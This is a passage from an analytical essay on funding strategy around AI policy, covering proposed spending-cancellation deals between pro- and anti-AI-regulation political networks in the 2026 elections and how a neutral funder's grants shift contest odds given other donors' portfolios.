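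The sides would also disagree about the size of the cuts. In Ord's scheme, a donor with $10,000 and an opponent with $1,000 can each cancel $1,000, leaving the larger donor $9,000 to spend. That is fair if only the difference between the gifts matters, as in the simple model of the pace case. If the ratio matters, equal cuts favour the richer side. In that case, if the AI networks had each given up $50 million, Public First would have had $13 million against $4 million, and its chance would have risen from 54 to 76 percent. To keep the ratio unchanged, Leading the Future should agree to give up only about 86 cents for each dollar its rival gives up. Ord's proposed website would let donors name such a rate, but each side would have to accept the other's estimate of what the money achieves.

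Checking whether each side kept an agreement would be difficult too. HR NEWS notes that Leading the Future's network includes a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. New groups can also replace those that withdraw. And a side that stopped spending but kept its reserves could still influence legislators who feared it would use them.

Spending fell late in the campaign without any deal. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general elections. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* repeats a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September. The most likely reason is that voters had turned against the industry, which made its support less useful to candidates.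 Leading the Future has told reporters that it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates the industry backs.

### Whose portfolio counts

Suppose other donors have given $100 million to campaigns for faster AI and $20 million to campaigns for slowing it, and the trustees add $5 million to each side. The totals are now $105 million and $25 million. In the contest model, the chance that the campaign for slowing wins rises from 16.7 to 19.2 percent, because $5 million is a larger proportional increase for the side with less money. The trustees meant to stay neutral but have in effect backed slowing. They could have achieved the same result by giving about $3.8 million to that side alone and keeping the other $6.2 million.

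They would have to give $8.33 million to the richer side and $1.67 million to the poorer one to leave the odds unchanged, and the money would then achieve nothing. To make the odds even, they would need to give $80 million to the side that favors slowing. But not knowing which side is right gives them no reason to want even odds, because with *p* at one half, moving the odds in either direction has an expected value of zero. The imbalance matters if they think the best policy lies between the two campaigns' aims and the richer side is pushing policy past it. In that case, they should give only to the poorer side.

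Other people's grants matter more directly when the bets are on different states of the world. Suppose alignment research already has $90 million and preparations for a long halt have $10 million, each is useful in a different one of two equally likely futures, and the good done in each future grows with the square root of the total spent on it. The trustees would do about a third more good by giving all of their $10 million to preparations for a halt than by splitting it evenly. A foundation that gave only to one cause could therefore do more to balance total funding than one that divided its money evenly.

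This reasoning can go wrong if other donors react. If the trustees' $10 million led another foundation to move $10 million from halt preparations to alignment research, the trustees would in effect have paid for the alignment research. Other donors' choices can also be evidence. Halt preparations may have little money because donors have overlooked them, or because the people who examined them found no good projects. The trustees would need to ask some of those people before treating the gap as an opportunity.

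The larger a funder is, the more closely its portfolio resembles the world's. Coefficient Giving says that it spreads its money across worldviews because of its size, and that smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one area. Whether the trustees count as a large funder depends on the field. Their $10 million would double the money for halt preparations in the example, but would add less than a tenth to the $117 million that the two networks spent on the 2026 elections.
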